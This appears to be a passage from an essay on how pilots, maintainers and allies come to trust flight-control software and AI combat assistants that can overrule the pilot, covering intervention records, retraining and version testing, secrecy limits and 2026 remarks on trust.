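This record should go to maintainers as soon as the aircraft lands. A short warning should also stay in the cockpit until somebody has examined the record, so that the next pilot sees it even if the paperwork is lost. In 2014, technicians on the ground helped the Lufthansa crew because the aircraft had automatically sent them the readings from all three vanes. A fighter under radio silence can't send readings in flight, so it would need to store the full record on board.

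Maintainers also need to know what a faulty part can make the software do. A technician who knows that a faulty vane can make the software move the tail will test it differently from one who thinks of it only as part of the airspeed system. After the accidents, the FAA required airlines to test both vanes on every MAX before it returned to service, using a fixture that holds the vane at a known angle. The manufacturer also added an independent final check to its repair instructions. This check should catch the kind of calibration error that led to the Lion Air crash.

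Over time, these records would also show how many interventions were unnecessary, and pilots should be able to see that number. If they hear only about the saves, a single false recovery in their own squadron may influence their opinion of the system more than all the saves do.

### Updates can make training stale

Airline pilots may fly for years before a flight-control function changes, but a learned agent could get a new version every few weeks. Search points out that a bug in the newest update can cause mistakes no matter how long or how well the agent has trained.

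Test results also apply only to the software version tested. The 1,670 successful recoveries by Auto GCAS are evidence about software that stayed much the same. If engineers retrain an agent after 1,670 successful tests, they can't assume the new version would have passed them all.

It would help to keep the software that can overrule the pilot separate from the agent that flies or gives advice. Engineers could then retrain the agent often and leave the overruling software unchanged for years. Any change to what that software can move, what triggers it or how the pilot stops it should require new simulator training before the next flight.

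Pilots would learn very little from a list of changes to the agent's code, because retraining can change its behaviour without anyone editing a rule. Testers could instead run the old and new versions through the same 10,000 recorded situations. If the two versions chose differently in 200 of them, pilots could study those 200 cases before flying with the new version.

Search proposes an "agent manual" that would apply to every aircraft using the same control software. In his example, a patrol area loses one corner. A human pilot would hardly notice the change, but an agent might start cutting across the area to cover more ground. With a common manual, one unit could describe the new behaviour in terms that every other unit understood, without waiting for each aircraft's own manual to change. This would work less well for crewed fighters, because the same agent may have different authority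 over the controls in different aircraft. Each aircraft's manual would still have to include instructions for stopping it.

### What secrecy may withhold

Some details of a combat assistant have to stay secret. An enemy who knew exactly which sensor mismatch turns off the ground-collision protection could try to cause it. Knowing how the assistant recognises a missile would help an enemy imitate one.

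Pilots can fly safely without most of these details, but they need to know that the function exists, what it can do to the aircraft, roughly when it will act and how to stop it. If a secret threshold affects any of these, pilots can learn its effects in the simulator without being told its value.

Disclosure is harder when the people who need it are outside the air force that owns the software. Allies fly many American fighters, and the student whose F-16 saved him over Arizona was a foreign pilot. A government that exports an aircraft may want to hide how its agent works, but it should not sell an aircraft that can move its own controls in ways the buyer's pilots have never heard of. If it can't disclose a function even in outline, it should remove or disable that function in the exported aircraft. Maintainers may have lower security clearances than pilots, but they too need to know which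 sensors can trigger an intervention.

### What airmen said about trust in 2026

Frank Kendall, a former US Air Force secretary, told a Washington think tank in July 2026 that trust in uncrewed wingmen would come from simulations and exercises. "You have to accumulate a basis for trust over time", he said (Stassis, 2026, *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations*). A blunter remark he made that week became the title of another piece (Stassis, 2026, *'Let the AI do it'*).

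The two remarks are compatible if experience comes first, but the kind of experience matters. Repeated exercises in which the agent works perfectly will make pilots trust it, but will not teach them to recognise when it is wrong. Exercises should therefore include jammed sensors, false data and bad advice.

*Will airmen trust AI?* (Tucker, 2026) reports that leaders and operators will need new doctrine, training and permissions to become comfortable with agents. Search adds that operators need to know what they are responsible for when a system's behaviour changes, and that without such guidance they will have no reason to trust the system or answer for what it does. He also expects operators under stress to fall back on intuition and reject whatever they do not understand. A pilot who does not understand an assistant that can take the controls could therefore turn it off before take-off,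 and would then have no protection after passing out in a dive.
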